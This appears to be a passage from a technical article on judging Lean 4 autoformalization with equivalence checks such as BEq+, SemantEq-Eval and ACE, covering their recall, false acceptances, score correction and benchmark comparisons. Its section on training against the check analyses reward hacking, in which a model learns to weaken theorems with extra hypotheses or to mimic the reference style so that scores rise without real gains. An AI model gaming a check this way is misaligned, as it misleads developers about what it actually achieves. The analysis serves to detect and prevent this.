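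Two sets, each of 50 pairs, test particular weaknesses. One pairs unrelated theorems, such as "n · 1 = n for every natural number n" and "s = s for every string s". BEq+ accepted 94% to 96% of these pairs, depending on its prover, while LeanScorer accepted 4% and ACE accepted none. In the other set, the paired statements differ slightly in meaning, for example because one also assumes that a group is commutative. LeanScorer accepted 42% of these pairs. ACE accepted none but was inconclusive on 26%.

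### What the two relations accept

The pairs below follow from the two definitions. "Yes" means that the relation treats the statements as equivalent.

| Pair | SemantEq | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| "If x > 1 then x² > 1" and "if x > 1 then x > 1 and x² > 1" | Yes, by rearrangement | No |
| a < b and a + 1 < b + 1 | Yes, by a bridge | No |
| A claim about all natural numbers and the same claim about all nonnegative integers | Yes | No |
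| "If n > 0 then 5 is prime" and "if n > 0 then √2 is irrational" | No ordinary chain | Yes |
| x + y = y + x and y + x = y + x | Yes, by a bridge | Yes |

SemantEq generally tolerates more differences in form than ACE. It is defined to treat a named property and its unfolded definition as the same, whereas ACE rejects a candidate that replaces `IsNilpotent x` with the condition that some power of x is 0. Unfolding `IsNilpotent` introduces an extra variable, the exponent, which ACE can't match with anything in the reference.

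The row about 5 and √2 shows a gap in SAE. Once the hypotheses match, SAE checks only whether the conclusions are provably equivalent, so any two true conclusions pass. Yu and colleagues mention a stricter version that would also compare the structure inside hypotheses and conclusions. The examples they print from their set of unrelated theorems have no hypotheses, so ACE's perfect result on that set may not cover this case. Most real conclusions can't be proved without their hypotheses, which limits the problem.

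Both definitions fail on the commutative law. SAE requires the left sides to be provably equal, and "x + y equals y + x" is what the theorem itself states. This problem affects every provable equation without hypotheses under SAE, but only those in the library under SemantEq. SemantEq-Eval also has the relevance audit as a second check, while ACE accepts a pair as soon as Lean proves the required comparisons.

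The two proposals also benefit differently from better provers. When GPT-5.6 Sol writes the proofs and SemantEq-ProofAudit checks them, the number of accepted pairs rises from 266 to 330 of 407. Replacing Aesop with GPT-5.6 Luna raises ACE's recall by only about two percentage points, because most of the good translations ACE rejects have variables or quantifiers it can't align, which a better prover doesn't fix.

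## When correct translations fail

On ProofNetVerif with reviewed labels, BEq+, SemantEq-Eval and ACE each reject more than a third of the translations that people consider equivalent to the reference. Each program rejects a pair when its search ends without acceptable proofs in both directions, so a rejection doesn't prove that the statements differ.

Often no program can prove that the candidate and the reference are not equivalent. If both are theorems, they are provably equivalent, so no Lean proof can show that they differ. A program can prove a difference only when one statement is true and the other false, or when it tests a stricter relation, as ACE does.

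### Proofs that a weak search misses

Of the 19 equivalent pairs that BEq rejects in Liu and colleagues' sample, ten fail because the language model misses a proof. One of them is an exercise about groups whose order is a product of two primes. It asks for a proof that no such group is simple, which means having no normal subgroups except itself and the trivial one. Here are the two versions, with the names changed:

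```lean
theorem groupA {G : Type*} [Group G] [Fintype G] {p q : ℕ}
    (hp : Prime p) (hq : Prime q) (hG : card G = p * q) :
    IsSimpleGroup G → False := sorry

theorem groupB (r s : ℕ) (hr : Nat.Prime r) (hs : Nat.Prime s)
    (H : Type*) [Group H] [Fintype H]
    (order : Fintype.card H = r * s) : ¬ IsSimpleGroup H := by
  have hr' : Prime r := Nat.prime_iff.mp hr
  have hs' : Prime s := Nat.prime_iff.mp hs
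  exact groupA hr' hs' order
```

The last three lines follow a proof by Liu and colleagues. The two conclusions are definitionally equal, so the only real difference is between `Nat.Prime`, Mathlib's definition for natural numbers, and `Prime`, its more general one. The theorem `Nat.prime_iff` shows that they are equivalent for natural numbers. The proof uses only `have` and `exact`, and it is structured like the proof for the even-order group theorem, with two intermediate facts instead of one. The proof of the other direction is just as short. BEq's model still failed to prove at least one direction, despite sixteen attempts at each. A stronger prover is the obvious remedy here.

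### Proofs that need a new object

Some proofs have to construct something before they can use the antecedent. Another of the ten pairs is about a function f with |f(t) − f(x)| ≤ |t − x|² for all real t and x:

```lean
theorem constA {f : ℝ → ℝ}
    (hf : ∀ x y, |f x - f y| ≤ |x - y| ^ 2) :
    ∃ c, f = fun _ => c := sorry

theorem constB (f : ℝ → ℝ)
    (h : ∀ t x, |f t - f x| ≤ |t - x| ^ 2) (x y : ℝ) :
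    f x = f y := sorry
```

To derive `constA` from `constB`, the prover has to supply the constant. The value `f 0` works, because `constB` then gives f x = f 0 for every x. Any other point would also work in place of 0, but neither statement provides one.

The 1983 olympiad problem requires a whole function. This is its reference, followed by the version of the candidate in which Li and colleagues made positivity a hypothesis, both slightly simplified:

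```lean
-- ℝ+ is the type of positive real numbers
theorem imoRef (f : ℝ+ → ℝ+) :
    f ∈ SolutionSet ↔ (∀ x y, f (x * f y) = y * f x) ∧
      (∀ ε, ∃ x, ∀ y, x < y → f y < ε)

theorem imoCand (f : ℝ → ℝ) (hf : ∀ x, 0 < x → 0 < f x) :
    (∀ x y, 0 < x → 0 < y → f (x * f y) = y * f x) ∧
      Tendsto f atTop (nhds 0) ↔ f ∈ Solutions
```

`SolutionSet` contains only the function 1/x, and `Solutions` contains every function that equals 1/x at all positive x. The candidate is about functions on all real numbers, but the `f` in the reference exists only on the positive ones. The proof therefore has to extend it:

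```lean
let F : ℝ → ℝ := fun x => if hx : 0 < x then ↑(f ⟨x, hx⟩) else 0
```

`F` agrees with `f` on positive numbers and is 0 elsewhere. The proof then applies the candidate to `F` and carries the result back to `f`, which takes dozens more lines. Neither BEq+ nor SemantEq-Eval has a step that could define `F`.

### Links that the library lacks

A search that rewrites with library theorems depends on what the library happens to state. Take this invented pair:

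```lean
theorem squareA (n : ℕ) (h : Nat.Coprime n 6) : n ^ 2 % 24 = 1
theorem squareB (n : ℕ) (h : n % 6 = 1 ∨ n % 6 = 5) : n ^ 2 % 24 = 1
```

Both hypotheses describe the numbers divisible by neither 2 nor 3, as anyone can confirm by checking the six remainders modulo 6. But SemantEq-Eval can match them only if equations and biconditionals already in the library lead from one to the other.

The library may also contain the right fact in a form that the search can't use. If Mathlib has "if P then Q" but not the converse, there is no biconditional to rewrite with. The same problem arises when a candidate assumes something that Mathlib proves outright, such as the continuity of the identity function on the real numbers. A proof of the reference from this candidate must supply that fact, which Mathlib states on its own rather than as a biconditional. In 53 of the implication proofs that GPT-5.6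 Sol wrote for Li and colleagues, the model supplied a fact of this sort. Others were that a particular interval is open, that a one-point set is compact, and that a particular number is prime.

### Different encodings and new definitions

Liu and colleagues attribute the other nine of BEq's 19 misses to differences that are small in ordinary mathematics and large in Lean. One exercise asks for a proof that infinitely many primes are congruent to −1 modulo 6:

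```lean
theorem primesA :
    Infinite {p : Nat.Primes // p ≡ -1 [ZMOD 6]} := sorry

theorem primesB :
    Set.Infinite {p : ℕ | Nat.Prime p ∧ p % 6 = 5} := sorry
```

`primesA` states that a type has infinitely many elements, each a prime together with a proof of the congruence. `primesB` is about a set of natural numbers. To derive `primesB` from `primesA`, the prover has to turn every element of the type into a number, show that different elements give different numbers, and translate a congruence between integers into a remainder of 5. Each step is routine, but the search has to find and combine all of them.

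New definitions are harder still, because the library can't contain any theorem about them. Suppose a candidate defines its own notion of an even number:

```lean
inductive Ev : ℕ → Prop
  | zero : Ev 0
  | step (n : ℕ) : Ev n → Ev (n + 2)

theorem evenA (n : ℕ) (h : Ev n) : Ev (n ^ 2)
theorem evenB (n : ℕ) (h : Even n) : Even (n ^ 2)
```

`Ev` and `Even` hold for the same numbers, but unfolding their definitions doesn't prove this. The proof requires induction, which neither BEq+'s scripts nor SemantEq-Eval's search includes.

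One of the nine misses looks like a correct rejection. The exercise asks for a proof that a ring R is commutative if x³ = x for every x in R:

```lean
theorem ringA {R : Type*} [Ring R] (h : ∀ x : R, x ^ 3 = x) :
    CommRing R := sorry

theorem ringB {R : Type*} [Ring R] (h : ∀ x : R, x ^ 3 = x)
    (x y : R) : x * y = y * x := sorry
```

Liu and colleagues count the pair as equivalent, despite calling the difference "subtle but fatal". But `CommRing R` is a complete ring structure with its own addition and multiplication, so `ringA` claims only that R can be given some commutative multiplication, not necessarily the one it already has. Every nonempty set can be made into a commutative ring, so the claim would hold even without the hypothesis. BEq's model tried to prove `ringB` from `ringA`, and Lean reported that the two multiplications didn't match.

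### Sources with two readings

Sometimes the candidate and the reference are both reasonable translations but are not equivalent. In exercise 1.4 of Rudin's analysis textbook, the difference comes from the term "ordered set", which Rudin uses for linear orders but other authors also use for partial orders.

```lean
-- reference
theorem boundsRef (α : Type*) [PartialOrder α] (s : Set α) (x y : α)
    (h₀ : s.Nonempty) (h₁ : x ∈ lowerBounds s)
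    (h₂ : y ∈ upperBounds s) : x ≤ y

-- candidate
theorem boundsCand {α : Type*} [LinearOrder α] {E : Set α}
    (hE : E.Nonempty) {a : α} (ha : ∀ e ∈ E, a ≤ e)
    {b : α} (hb : ∀ e ∈ E, e ≤ b) : a ≤ b
```

The candidate is closer to the book than the reference is, but a check against the reference should reject it because the reference is more general. Li and colleagues changed the labels of four such candidates to "not equivalent", although each is faithful to the exercise. A second reference would solve this problem, as would a person who compares the candidate with the English. A better prover would not help and could even do harm, since GPT-5.6 Sol derived the reference by applying the candidate to an order on propositions.

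### Recall on ProofNet and Con-NF

How often these causes matter depends on the benchmark. Liu and colleagues manually checked about 100 well-formed outputs from each version of RAutoformalizer on each of two benchmarks, ProofNet and Con-NF, except in one case where only 78 existed. They stratified each sample by whether BEq had proved neither direction, one direction, or both. The three groups make up about the same share of each sample as of the full output, so the recall figures need no reweighting.

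| Benchmark | Version of RAutoformalizer | Good translations | Accepted by BEq | Recall | Bad translations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofNet | No lookup of definitions | 31 | 22 | 71.0% | 0 of 70 |
| ProofNet | With lookup | 33 | 22 | 66.7% | 0 of 67 |
| ProofNet | Given the correct definitions | 44 | 32 | 72.7% | 0 of 57 |
| Con-NF | No lookup of definitions | 29 | 29 | 100% | 0 of 49 |
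| Con-NF | With lookup | 56 | 55 | 98.2% | 0 of 44 |
| Con-NF | Given the correct definitions | 77 | 74 | 96.1% | 0 of 23 |

In total, BEq accepted 70% of the correct translations on ProofNet and 98% on Con-NF. Liu and colleagues conclude that BEq is robust. Surprisingly, though, it missed a much smaller share of correct translations on Con-NF's research-level set theory than on ProofNet's undergraduate exercises.

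The most likely explanation is how Con-NF was made, although this is an inference that the paper doesn't test. Con-NF's machine-written English probably follows the order and wording of the Lean statements. Liu and colleagues used the same procedure on Mathlib to produce RAutoformalizer's training data, so the model has learned to turn this kind of description back into Lean. When it succeeds, its output is probably close to the original Lean, which makes the two easy to prove equivalent. ProofNet's English comes from textbooks whose authors never saw the references, which leaves more room for different encodings.

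The specialized vocabulary of Con-NF may also contribute, because a theorem about a project's own definitions can usually be stated in fewer ways. One could separate the two explanations by having mathematicians rewrite the English for some of the theorems and measuring recall again. Until someone does this, the 98% figure is a poor guide to BEq's recall on text that mathematicians wrote.

### What more search adds

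Li and colleagues measured how much recall SemantEq-Eval gains from a larger search. They used the 407 equivalent pairs on which they also tested GPT-5.6 Sol. Of these, 369 come from ProofNetVerif and 38 from a set they assembled from other benchmarks. They varied how many library bridges the program may apply in a row, how many it tries at each step, and how many intermediate statements it keeps. The table shows four of the eleven settings, with BEq+ for comparison.

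| Search | Recall | Mean time per pair | Total CPU time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEq+ | 60.2% | 6.3 s | 0.71 h |
| SemantEq-Eval, default | 65.4% | 30.5 s | 3.45 h |
| Twice as many bridges per step | 65.8% | 43.2 s | 4.88 h |
| Two bridges in a row | 66.1% | 50.7 s | 5.73 h |
| Eight in a row, four times the bridges and intermediate statements | 66.1% | 271.3 s | 30.67 h |

Using 8.9 times as much CPU time gains at most three pairs. The median time stays at two seconds in every setting because the extra time goes to pairs that fail. BEq+ has higher recall when each pair gets less than about 15 seconds, and SemantEq-Eval has higher recall with more time.

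Li and colleagues conclude that the program is limited by its set of operations, not its budget. The program rearranges, rewrites and matches what is already there, and a larger budget lets it do more of this but not define a function such as `F` or prove a missing biconditional. GPT-5.6 Sol can do both, and with the prompt that asked for faithful proofs, it produced certified proofs for 75 of the 141 pairs that the default search rejects.

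The definition of SemantEq allows a proof to replace a variable with a newly built term, as in the chain from natural numbers to nonnegative integers. The program leaves out most such constructions because it has no good way to choose among them, so the plateau doesn't show that the relation is too narrow. Part of the plateau may also come from the relevance audit, which uses the same procedures and time budget as the search, so a larger budget also gives the program more chances to refuse a direction.

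### Compiling proofs that the audit refuses

With a strong model as the prover, correct translations fail more often because the audit rejects a proof than because the model can't find one. Under the best prompt, SemantEq-ProofAudit fails to certify 77 of the 407 equivalent pairs. For 57 of them, the model wrote compiling proofs in both directions, but the audit rejected at least one. The other 20 lacked a working proof.

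A refusal applies to one proof, and another proof of the same implication might pass. When the prompt asked for the shortest proof, 58 equivalent pairs had no certified direction, compared with 27 when it asked for a faithful one. Feedback can also help, since the proof that uses `F` passed only after three rounds of revision.

### Examining rejected pairs

Someone who has to judge a batch of rejections can rule out the cheap explanations first.

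The first step is to confirm that both statements, and any definitions they depend on, typecheck on the Lean and Mathlib versions that the check uses. Li and colleagues, for example, lost 62 of 4,088 proof directions because the proofs no longer compiled on the slightly newer Lean version they used for the audit. If both sides define the same name differently, one of the definitions needs a new name. Running the check on each reference paired with itself also helps, since a failure there usually points to a fault in the setup.

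Next, look at which direction failed. If the program derived the candidate from the reference but not the reverse, the candidate may be too weak, so look for an extra hypothesis, a narrower domain or a missing part of the conclusion. If only the reverse succeeded, look for a dropped hypothesis or an added claim. If both failed, compare the encodings. The direction is a guide to where the difference lies, but weak evidence of whether the translation is wrong, as Li and colleagues' counts of rejected pairs show:

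| Check | Equivalent, one direction failed | Equivalent, both failed | Not equivalent, one direction failed | Not equivalent, both failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEq+ | 29 | 133 | 26 | 76 |
| SemantEq-Eval | 58 | 83 | 34 | 70 |
| Audit, faithful prompt | 50 | 27 | 67 | 37 |

With the audit, only one direction failed for 65% of the rejected equivalent pairs and for 64% of the non-equivalent ones.

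A stronger prover can then try the remaining pairs, but its proofs should be audited, not accepted just because they compile. In Li and colleagues' experiment, running one prompt on the 511 pairs took about two hours and 80 to 85 million input tokens, most of them cached. The prover can also be asked for a counterexample to the candidate, which would show that the two statements are not equivalent if the reference is true.

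Refused proofs are also worth reading. An exercise in Munkres's topology textbook asks the reader to prove that an open map (one that sends open sets to open sets) is open when restricted to an open subspace A. One candidate states only that the image of A is open. GPT-5.6 Sol derived the reference by applying this candidate to other open sets inside A. The audit refused the proof because those sets are not named in the reference and are what the candidate leaves out.

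Finally, people should review random samples of the pairs that are still rejected, one from those that failed in one direction and one from those that failed in both. The reviewers should record whether the candidate makes the same claim as the reference, whether it is faithful to the English, and what caused the rejection. They should also review some accepted pairs, without knowing the verdicts, because a review of rejections alone would miss the mistakes that raise a score. A sample of 100 rejected pairs gives the share of good translations among the rejected pairs to within about 8 percentage points if that share is near 20%. If one cause recurs, such as a project's own definition of a familiar notion, it may be enough to prove the missing connection once and add it to the library that the check searches.

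## Turning verdicts into a score and using it

An equivalence check gives a verdict on each pair, while papers report one number per system. For N problems with k attempts at each, Liu and colleagues define

BEq@k = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ [Cᵢⱼ ~ Rᵢ],

where Cᵢⱼ is the j-th candidate for problem i, Rᵢ is its reference, and the bracket is 1 if the pair passes BEq and 0 otherwise. A problem counts if any of its k candidates passes.

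BEq@1 estimates how often a single translation is right. For larger k, BEq@k counts a success if any of the k candidates is proved equivalent to the reference. When a theorem has no reference yet, this check can't identify the correct candidate. BEq@8 is therefore useful to someone who plans to read all eight candidates, but it doesn't measure the accuracy of any single output.

The two numbers can rank systems differently. Suppose one system always solves the same 15% of problems, and another has a one in ten chance on every attempt at every problem. With perfect checking, the first scores 15% whatever k is. The second scores 10% with one attempt and 57% with eight. Something similar happens in Liu and colleagues' results on ProofNet:

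| System | BEq@1 | BEq@8 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2.5, prompted | 9.89% | 10.96% |
| Lean Workbook model | 8.56% | 9.89% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 7.22% | 12.83% |

GPT-4o moves from last to first. This may be partly because the Lean Workbook model used beam search, which tends to return near-copies, while the other two models sampled at random.

Extra attempts also give the check more chances to make a mistake. If it accepts 1% of wrong candidates and its errors are independent, it will accept at least one of eight wrong candidates about 8% of the time.

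A system can generate many candidates and still be scored on a single output, as long as it picks that output without using the reference. Poiroux and colleagues had GPT-4o write 50 candidates per exercise, dropped those that failed to typecheck, and kept the one whose text was most similar to the rest. With this method, GPT-4o's BEq+ score on ProofNet# rose from 18.5% to 23.4%.

### Agreement with human totals

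BEq+ misses about half of all good translations, but its totals could still rank systems correctly if it missed about the same share for every system. To test this, Poiroux and colleagues compared BEq+ totals with human-judged accuracy for 65 combinations of model and method on ProofNet#.

| Measure | Pearson correlation | Kendall correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Typecheck rate | 0.655 | 0.560 |
| BEq_L | 0.966 | 0.846 |
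| BEq+ | 0.974 | 0.872 |

The Pearson coefficient measures how close the points lie to a straight line. Kendall's coefficient, leaving ties aside, is the share of system pairs that both measures rank the same way minus the share that they rank in opposite ways. A value of 0.872 therefore means that BEq+ and the human evaluators order about 6% of pairs differently. For the typecheck rate, the figure is 22%.

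This is good evidence that BEq+ can separate weak systems from strong ones. It is weaker evidence about two systems that are close together, because the 65 points cover a wide range of accuracy and many are variants of the same few models. They also share one benchmark and one team of annotators. Six of the results show how the relation changes along the range:

| Model and method | Accuracy judged by people | BEq+ score |
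|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, one attempt | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Llemma 7B, one attempt | 10.9% | 6.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, chosen from 50 | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| Llemma 7B, chosen from 50 | 29.3% | 17.9% |
| GPT-4o, one attempt | 31.0% | 18.5% |
| GPT-4o, chosen from 50 | 45.1% | 23.4% |

Both columns rank the systems in the same order, but the gaps between systems differ. Choosing from 50 candidates improved GPT-4o by 14.1 points according to human judges and by 4.9 according to BEq+. The BEq+ score falls from 100% of the true accuracy in the first row to 52% in the last, probably because better systems also formalize the longer exercises correctly, and BEq+ has lower recall on those.

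### Correcting a pass rate

Someone who knows a check's error rates can estimate the true accuracy behind a score. Let p be the share of candidates that are correct, r the check's recall, and f the share of wrong candidates that it accepts. The pass rate q consists of correct candidates that pass and wrong ones that pass:

q = p × r + (1 − p) × f.

Solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (r − f).

Li and colleagues provide the counts for BEq+ on the ProofNetVerif test split. By the published labels, it accepts 230 of 471 equivalent pairs and 8 of 832 non-equivalent ones, so r = 48.8% and f = 0.96%. A score of 20% then implies

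p = (0.200 − 0.0096) / (0.488 − 0.0096) ≈ 40%.

With their revised labels, r is 228/369 and f is 10/934, so the same score implies an accuracy of 31%. The difference arises mostly because the revised labels record whether a statement is equivalent to the reference, not whether it is faithful to the English.

The correction also magnifies sampling error. On a test set of 186 exercises, a score of 20% has a margin of about 6 points. With the published labels, dividing by r − f roughly doubles that margin, so the true accuracy could be anywhere from 28% to 52%, even if r and f were known exactly.

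The formula reduces the average error of the six BEq+ scores in the table above from 8.8 points to 3.5. Every corrected score is higher than the human accuracy, by as much as 6 points for Llemma 7B. The test also favors the formula, because the labels used to estimate r and f come from the same evaluation as the human accuracies.

The pairs used to estimate r and f all typecheck, so the formula should be applied only to candidates that typecheck. On the research-level benchmark RLM25, Llama 3 8B without file context had a typecheck rate of 2.80% and a BEq+ score of 0.40%. The pass rate among candidates that typecheck is therefore 0.40/2.80, or 14%, which implies that 28% of them are correct. Multiplying by the typecheck rate gives an overall accuracy of about 0.8%. Putting 0.40% directly into the formula would give a negative accuracy.

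The formula also shows that an acceptance is stronger evidence of correctness for some systems than for others. The next table keeps r and f at their values for the published labels and varies only the share of correct candidates.

| Correct candidates | BEq+ score | Accepted candidates that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 36% (the test split) | 18.3% | 96.6% |
| 20% | 10.5% | 92.7% |
| 10% | 5.7% | 84.9% |
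| 5% | 3.4% | 72.8% |
| 1% | 1.4% | 33.9% |

The precision of 96.6% holds only when the proportion of correct candidates is similar to the test split's. The other precision figures are rough, because f is estimated from only eight errors. If 5% of candidates are correct, the true precision could be between 58% and 86%. When fewer than about 1.8% of candidates are correct, false acceptances outnumber false rejections, so BEq+ overstates the accuracy instead of understating it.

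### When the better system scores lower

The correction applies the same recall to every system. If recall differs between systems, a check can rank them in the wrong order. The following example compares two hypothetical systems on a benchmark with 100 short, 100 medium and 100 long references. It uses the recall figures that Poiroux and colleagues measured for BEq+ and leaves out false acceptances.

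| Reference length | BEq+ recall | A: correct | A: accepted | B: correct | B: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 62.5% | 56 | 35 | 24 | 15 |
| Medium | 41.0% | 20 | 8 | 34 | 14 |
| Long | 29.6% | 10 | 3 | 37 | 11 |
| All | | 86 | 46 | 95 | 40 |

B translates more statements correctly (31.7% against 28.7%), but A has the higher score (15.3% against 13.3%). Correcting both scores with the same r and f can't change the order, because a higher q always gives a higher p. Reporting results separately for each length would expose the problem.

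Differences in style can have the same effect. Feng, Lou and Sharma (2026), in *Surface Sensitivity in Lean 4 Autoformalization*, give two translations of the claim that x² = −1 has infinitely many solutions in the quaternions, a four-dimensional extension of the real numbers:

```lean
Set.Infinite {x : Quaternion ℝ | x ^ 2 = -1}

∃ f : ℕ → Quaternion ℝ,
  Function.Injective f ∧ ∀ n, (f n) * (f n) = -1
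```

The first formalization states that the set of solutions is infinite, and the second lists infinitely many different solutions. They are equivalent, but BEq+ can prove only one direction of the equivalence. A system that tends to use the second style would lose points on every such exercise, and we could detect this only by having people label that system's own output.

### Estimating accuracy from a human sample

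Liu and colleagues used their human labels for the three versions of RAutoformalizer to estimate each version's accuracy:

Human@1 = typecheck rate × share of sampled well-formed candidates that people accept.

For the main version on ProofNet, the typecheck rate is 57.22% and people accepted 33 of 100 candidates, so Human@1 is 18.88%. Here are the results for all three versions:

| Version of RAutoformalizer | ProofNet BEq@1 | ProofNet Human@1 | Con-NF BEq@1 | Con-NF Human@1 |
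|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lookup of definitions | 11.50% | 16.00% | 3.02% | 3.02% |
| With lookup | 12.30% | 18.88% | 11.45% | 11.48% |
| Given the correct definitions | 23.26% | 31.80% | 44.85% | 46.55% |

On ProofNet, BEq@1 is only about 70% of Human@1. On Con-NF the two nearly agree, as BEq's recall of 98% there would suggest.

The correct definitions clearly help on both benchmarks, and the lookup clearly helps on Con-NF. Liu and colleagues see a clear improvement from each version to the next, but the ProofNet sample is too small to show one between the first two versions. The two versions' estimates differ by less than 3 points, and each has a margin of about 5 points.

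Combining the human labels with BEq's verdicts on the full output would make the estimate more precise. With lookup, BEq accepted candidates for 12.30% of the ProofNet problems, and all 22 of the accepted candidates in the sample were correct. Another 44.92% of the problems have a candidate that typechecks but fails BEq. In the sample, 11 of 78 such candidates were correct, or 14.1%. If every accepted candidate is correct, the accuracy is

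12.30% + 44.92% × 0.141 ≈ 18.6%.

This estimate is almost the same as Human@1, but its margin of error is about 3.5 points instead of 5, because the only uncertain part is the share of good translations among the rejected candidates.

### Comparing published scores

Published scores for the same model can differ by a factor of six. All of these are for versions of GPT-4o from 2024:

| Check | Benchmark | Attempts | Score |
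|---|---|---|---|
| BEq | ProofNet, uncorrected | One | 7.22% |
| BEq | ProofNet, uncorrected | Best of eight | 12.83% |
| BEq+ | ProofNet# | One | 18.5% |
| BEq+ | ProofNet# | One, chosen from 50 | 23.4% |
| BEq | FineLeanCorpus, five subsets | Best of eight | 13.5% to 44% |

In both the first and third rows, the model gets one attempt at essentially the same exercises. But the third row uses corrected references, a different check, and twelve worked examples in the prompt instead of three, and we can't tell from the scores how much each change contributed.

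The last row comes from Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Autoformalization Using Direct Dependency Retrieval*. They trained a model to name the Mathlib definitions a translation will need, and tested it on 1,000 statements from FineLeanCorpus, a collection of more than 500,000 pairs of English and Lean statements. With this help, DeepSeek-R1 reached a BEq@8 of 20% to 51.5%, depending on the subset. These figures shouldn't be set beside any single-attempt score, or beside a BEq@8 on ProofNet, because the references are of a different quality. One asks for the probability that two spins of a six-part spinner differ by at most 2, and its conclusion has the form

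```lean
(number of outcomes) / 36 = 2 / 3
```

in natural numbers. Lean rounds both sides down to 0, so the reference only states that 0 = 0. Another turns "the time it takes for Usain to run a whole lap is 42" into the claim that some positive number equals 42.

Comparisons within the paper are safer because every system is scored on the same statements and references. On one subset, for example, giving RAutoformalizer the five definitions that its original lookup ranks highest raised the typecheck rate from 76.5% to 80.5% but lowered BEq@8 from 29.5% to 14.5%.

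Newer models don't necessarily have higher published scores. Feng and colleagues tested o1, o3, o4-mini and GPT-5.4 on about 100 problems each and report BEq+ accuracies of 4.9% to 11.0%. GPT-4o scored higher, with 18.5% on ProofNet#, but GPT-5.4 is surely not a worse translator. The difference more likely comes from the prompt, the Lean version or the code that assembles the files. The 2026 results for translation between proof assistants aren't comparable either, because those models received formal statements as input.

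Jana and colleagues report that AIProver raises the semantic correctness of its base model from 15.7% to 36.7%. This is a best-of-four score on theorems that have no public Lean version, so it should not be ranked with the other scores.

### Rewording the English

A score also depends on how the benchmark words its problems. Feng and colleagues wrote 60 rules that reword a problem without changing its meaning or formulas, for example by replacing "if" with "whenever" or "prove that" with "we show that". A model translates both wordings, and BEq+ compares the two translations with each other. If either translation fails to compile, the pair counts as inconsistent.

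The four OpenAI models were consistent on 19.1% to 49.5% of pairs from ProofNet# and 44.5% to 55.5% of pairs from miniF2F. Kimina, a 7-billion-parameter autoformalizer, was consistent on none of the 74 pairs where a rule changed the wording of a condition, but on more than half of the pairs for each of the other rules.

Feng and colleagues conclude that rewording a statement affects whether its translation compiles but not what the translation means. For example, o1 correctly translates "if |G| = 132 then G is not simple". But when the sentence reads "|G| = 132 implies G is not simple", it writes `SimpleGroup`, which Mathlib doesn't contain, instead of `IsSimpleGroup`. They base their conclusion on 602 pairs in which both translations reportedly compile, all of them equivalent by BEq+.

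The paper's figures cast doubt on this count. On ProofNet#, both translations compile for at most 14.3% of any model's pairs, yet every model is consistent on at least 19.1%. This is impossible if a consistent pair must compile. The compile rates also match the rates at which translations are equivalent to the reference in every row. If the 602 pairs are those in which both translations passed the equivalence check against the reference, it is almost automatic that they agree with each other.

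Two of the paper's three examples also point the other way. In one, BEq+ rejects the second quaternion translation, although the code is valid and the meaning is right. The other asks for a proof that the integers modulo n are not a group under multiplication when n > 1:

```lean
-- original wording
¬ Nonempty (Group (ZMod n))
-- reworded
∃ a : ZMod n, ∀ b, a * b ≠ 1
```

Feng and colleagues count the first translation as correct because it is equivalent to the reference, and give the second no point because it makes a weaker claim. But the first states that these n elements can't form a group under any operation. That is false because they form one under addition, so the reference must be false too. The second, which came from the rewording, is the better translation. It states that some element has no inverse, which is true of 0 and is why the exercise's claim is true.

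The study's proposal is still sound. A benchmark can include several wordings of each problem and report the share of pairs in which a translation fails to typecheck and the share of well-formed pairs judged to differ in meaning. Reducing typecheck failures requires better knowledge of Lean and Mathlib, while reducing differences in meaning requires better reading of the problem. People should check a sample of the pairs judged to differ, because some of them will be false rejections.

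### Training against the check

Developers can also use verdicts to improve a system, most simply by keeping the accepted translations as training data. False rejections then mostly reduce the amount of data, while every false acceptance adds a wrong example. The base-rate table shows that wrong examples will collect on problems the system almost never translates correctly, where most acceptances may be false.

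Reinforcement learning uses the verdict as a reward, so errors of both kinds affect what the system learns. Li and colleagues note that a check that rejects valid rewordings holds back a system trained against it. The system learns to write in whatever form the check can match to the reference. Suppose 40% of a system's translations are correct both before and after training, but training moves them closer to the style of the references and raises the recall of BEq+ from 49% to 70%. The score would rise from 20% to 29% with no increase in correct translations. The old values of r and f no longer apply to such a system, so its developers need new human labels.

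AIProver's reward creates another incentive. Jana and colleagues included partial credit in the reward so that the model could learn from partial successes, which Lean's yes-or-no verdict doesn't allow.

Now suppose the model faces a hard theorem. It could translate the theorem faithfully and finish the proof with probability s, or add a hypothesis that makes the theorem easy and be sure of finishing. A faithful translation earns 0.50 with an unfinished proof and at least 0.90 with a complete one. The reference implies the weakened version, so one direction passes and the reward is 0.60. The expected rewards are

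faithful: 0.50 + 0.40 × s (at least), weakened: 0.60.

Weakening raises the expected reward whenever s is below 25% if a full success earns the minimum reward of 0.90, or below 20% if it earns the maximum of 1. The rule against statements that the check can prove alone doesn't remove this incentive, because the model may be able to prove a theorem that is too hard for the check's short search. A human review of the one-direction successes could show whether AIProver's model learned to weaken statements.

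The same reward guides changes to AIProver's harness, the software that manages the model's tools and context. After each round, the program keeps the new model and harness only if their average reward on held-out problems has improved. This protects against memorizing the training problems, but not against exploiting the check. A trick that earns reward on the training problems will usually earn it on the held-out ones too. Detecting such tricks requires a second measure that plays no part in training, such as a human sample or a stricter audit of the equivalence proofs.

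### What to report

A reader can interpret a reference-based score if the paper states:

- the exact copy of the benchmark, and any references that the researchers corrected or excluded
- the Lean and Mathlib versions, and whether the system knew them
- the prompt, including worked examples and any surrounding file
- the number of attempts, and whether the reference helped to choose among them
- the check and its version, with its prover, permitted tactics, number of proof attempts and time limit
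- the typecheck rate, separately from the pass rate
- how many pairs failed because of a timeout or a software error
- whether training or model selection used the same check
- human verdicts on random samples of accepted and rejected candidates

The results can be reported in a few sentences, as in this invented example. A system makes one attempt at each of 186 exercises. Of its translations, 140 typecheck (75%) and 52 pass BEq+ (28%). Reviewers who don't know the verdicts compare all 52 accepted translations, and a random 50 of the 88 that typecheck but fail BEq+, with the English. They judge 51 of the accepted translations and 10 of the sampled rejections faithful. Scaling the 10 up to all 88 rejections gives about 18, so the system translated about 69 of the 186 exercises correctly, or 37%. Reviewing only a sample of the rejections adds a margin of error of 3 to 4 percentage points.
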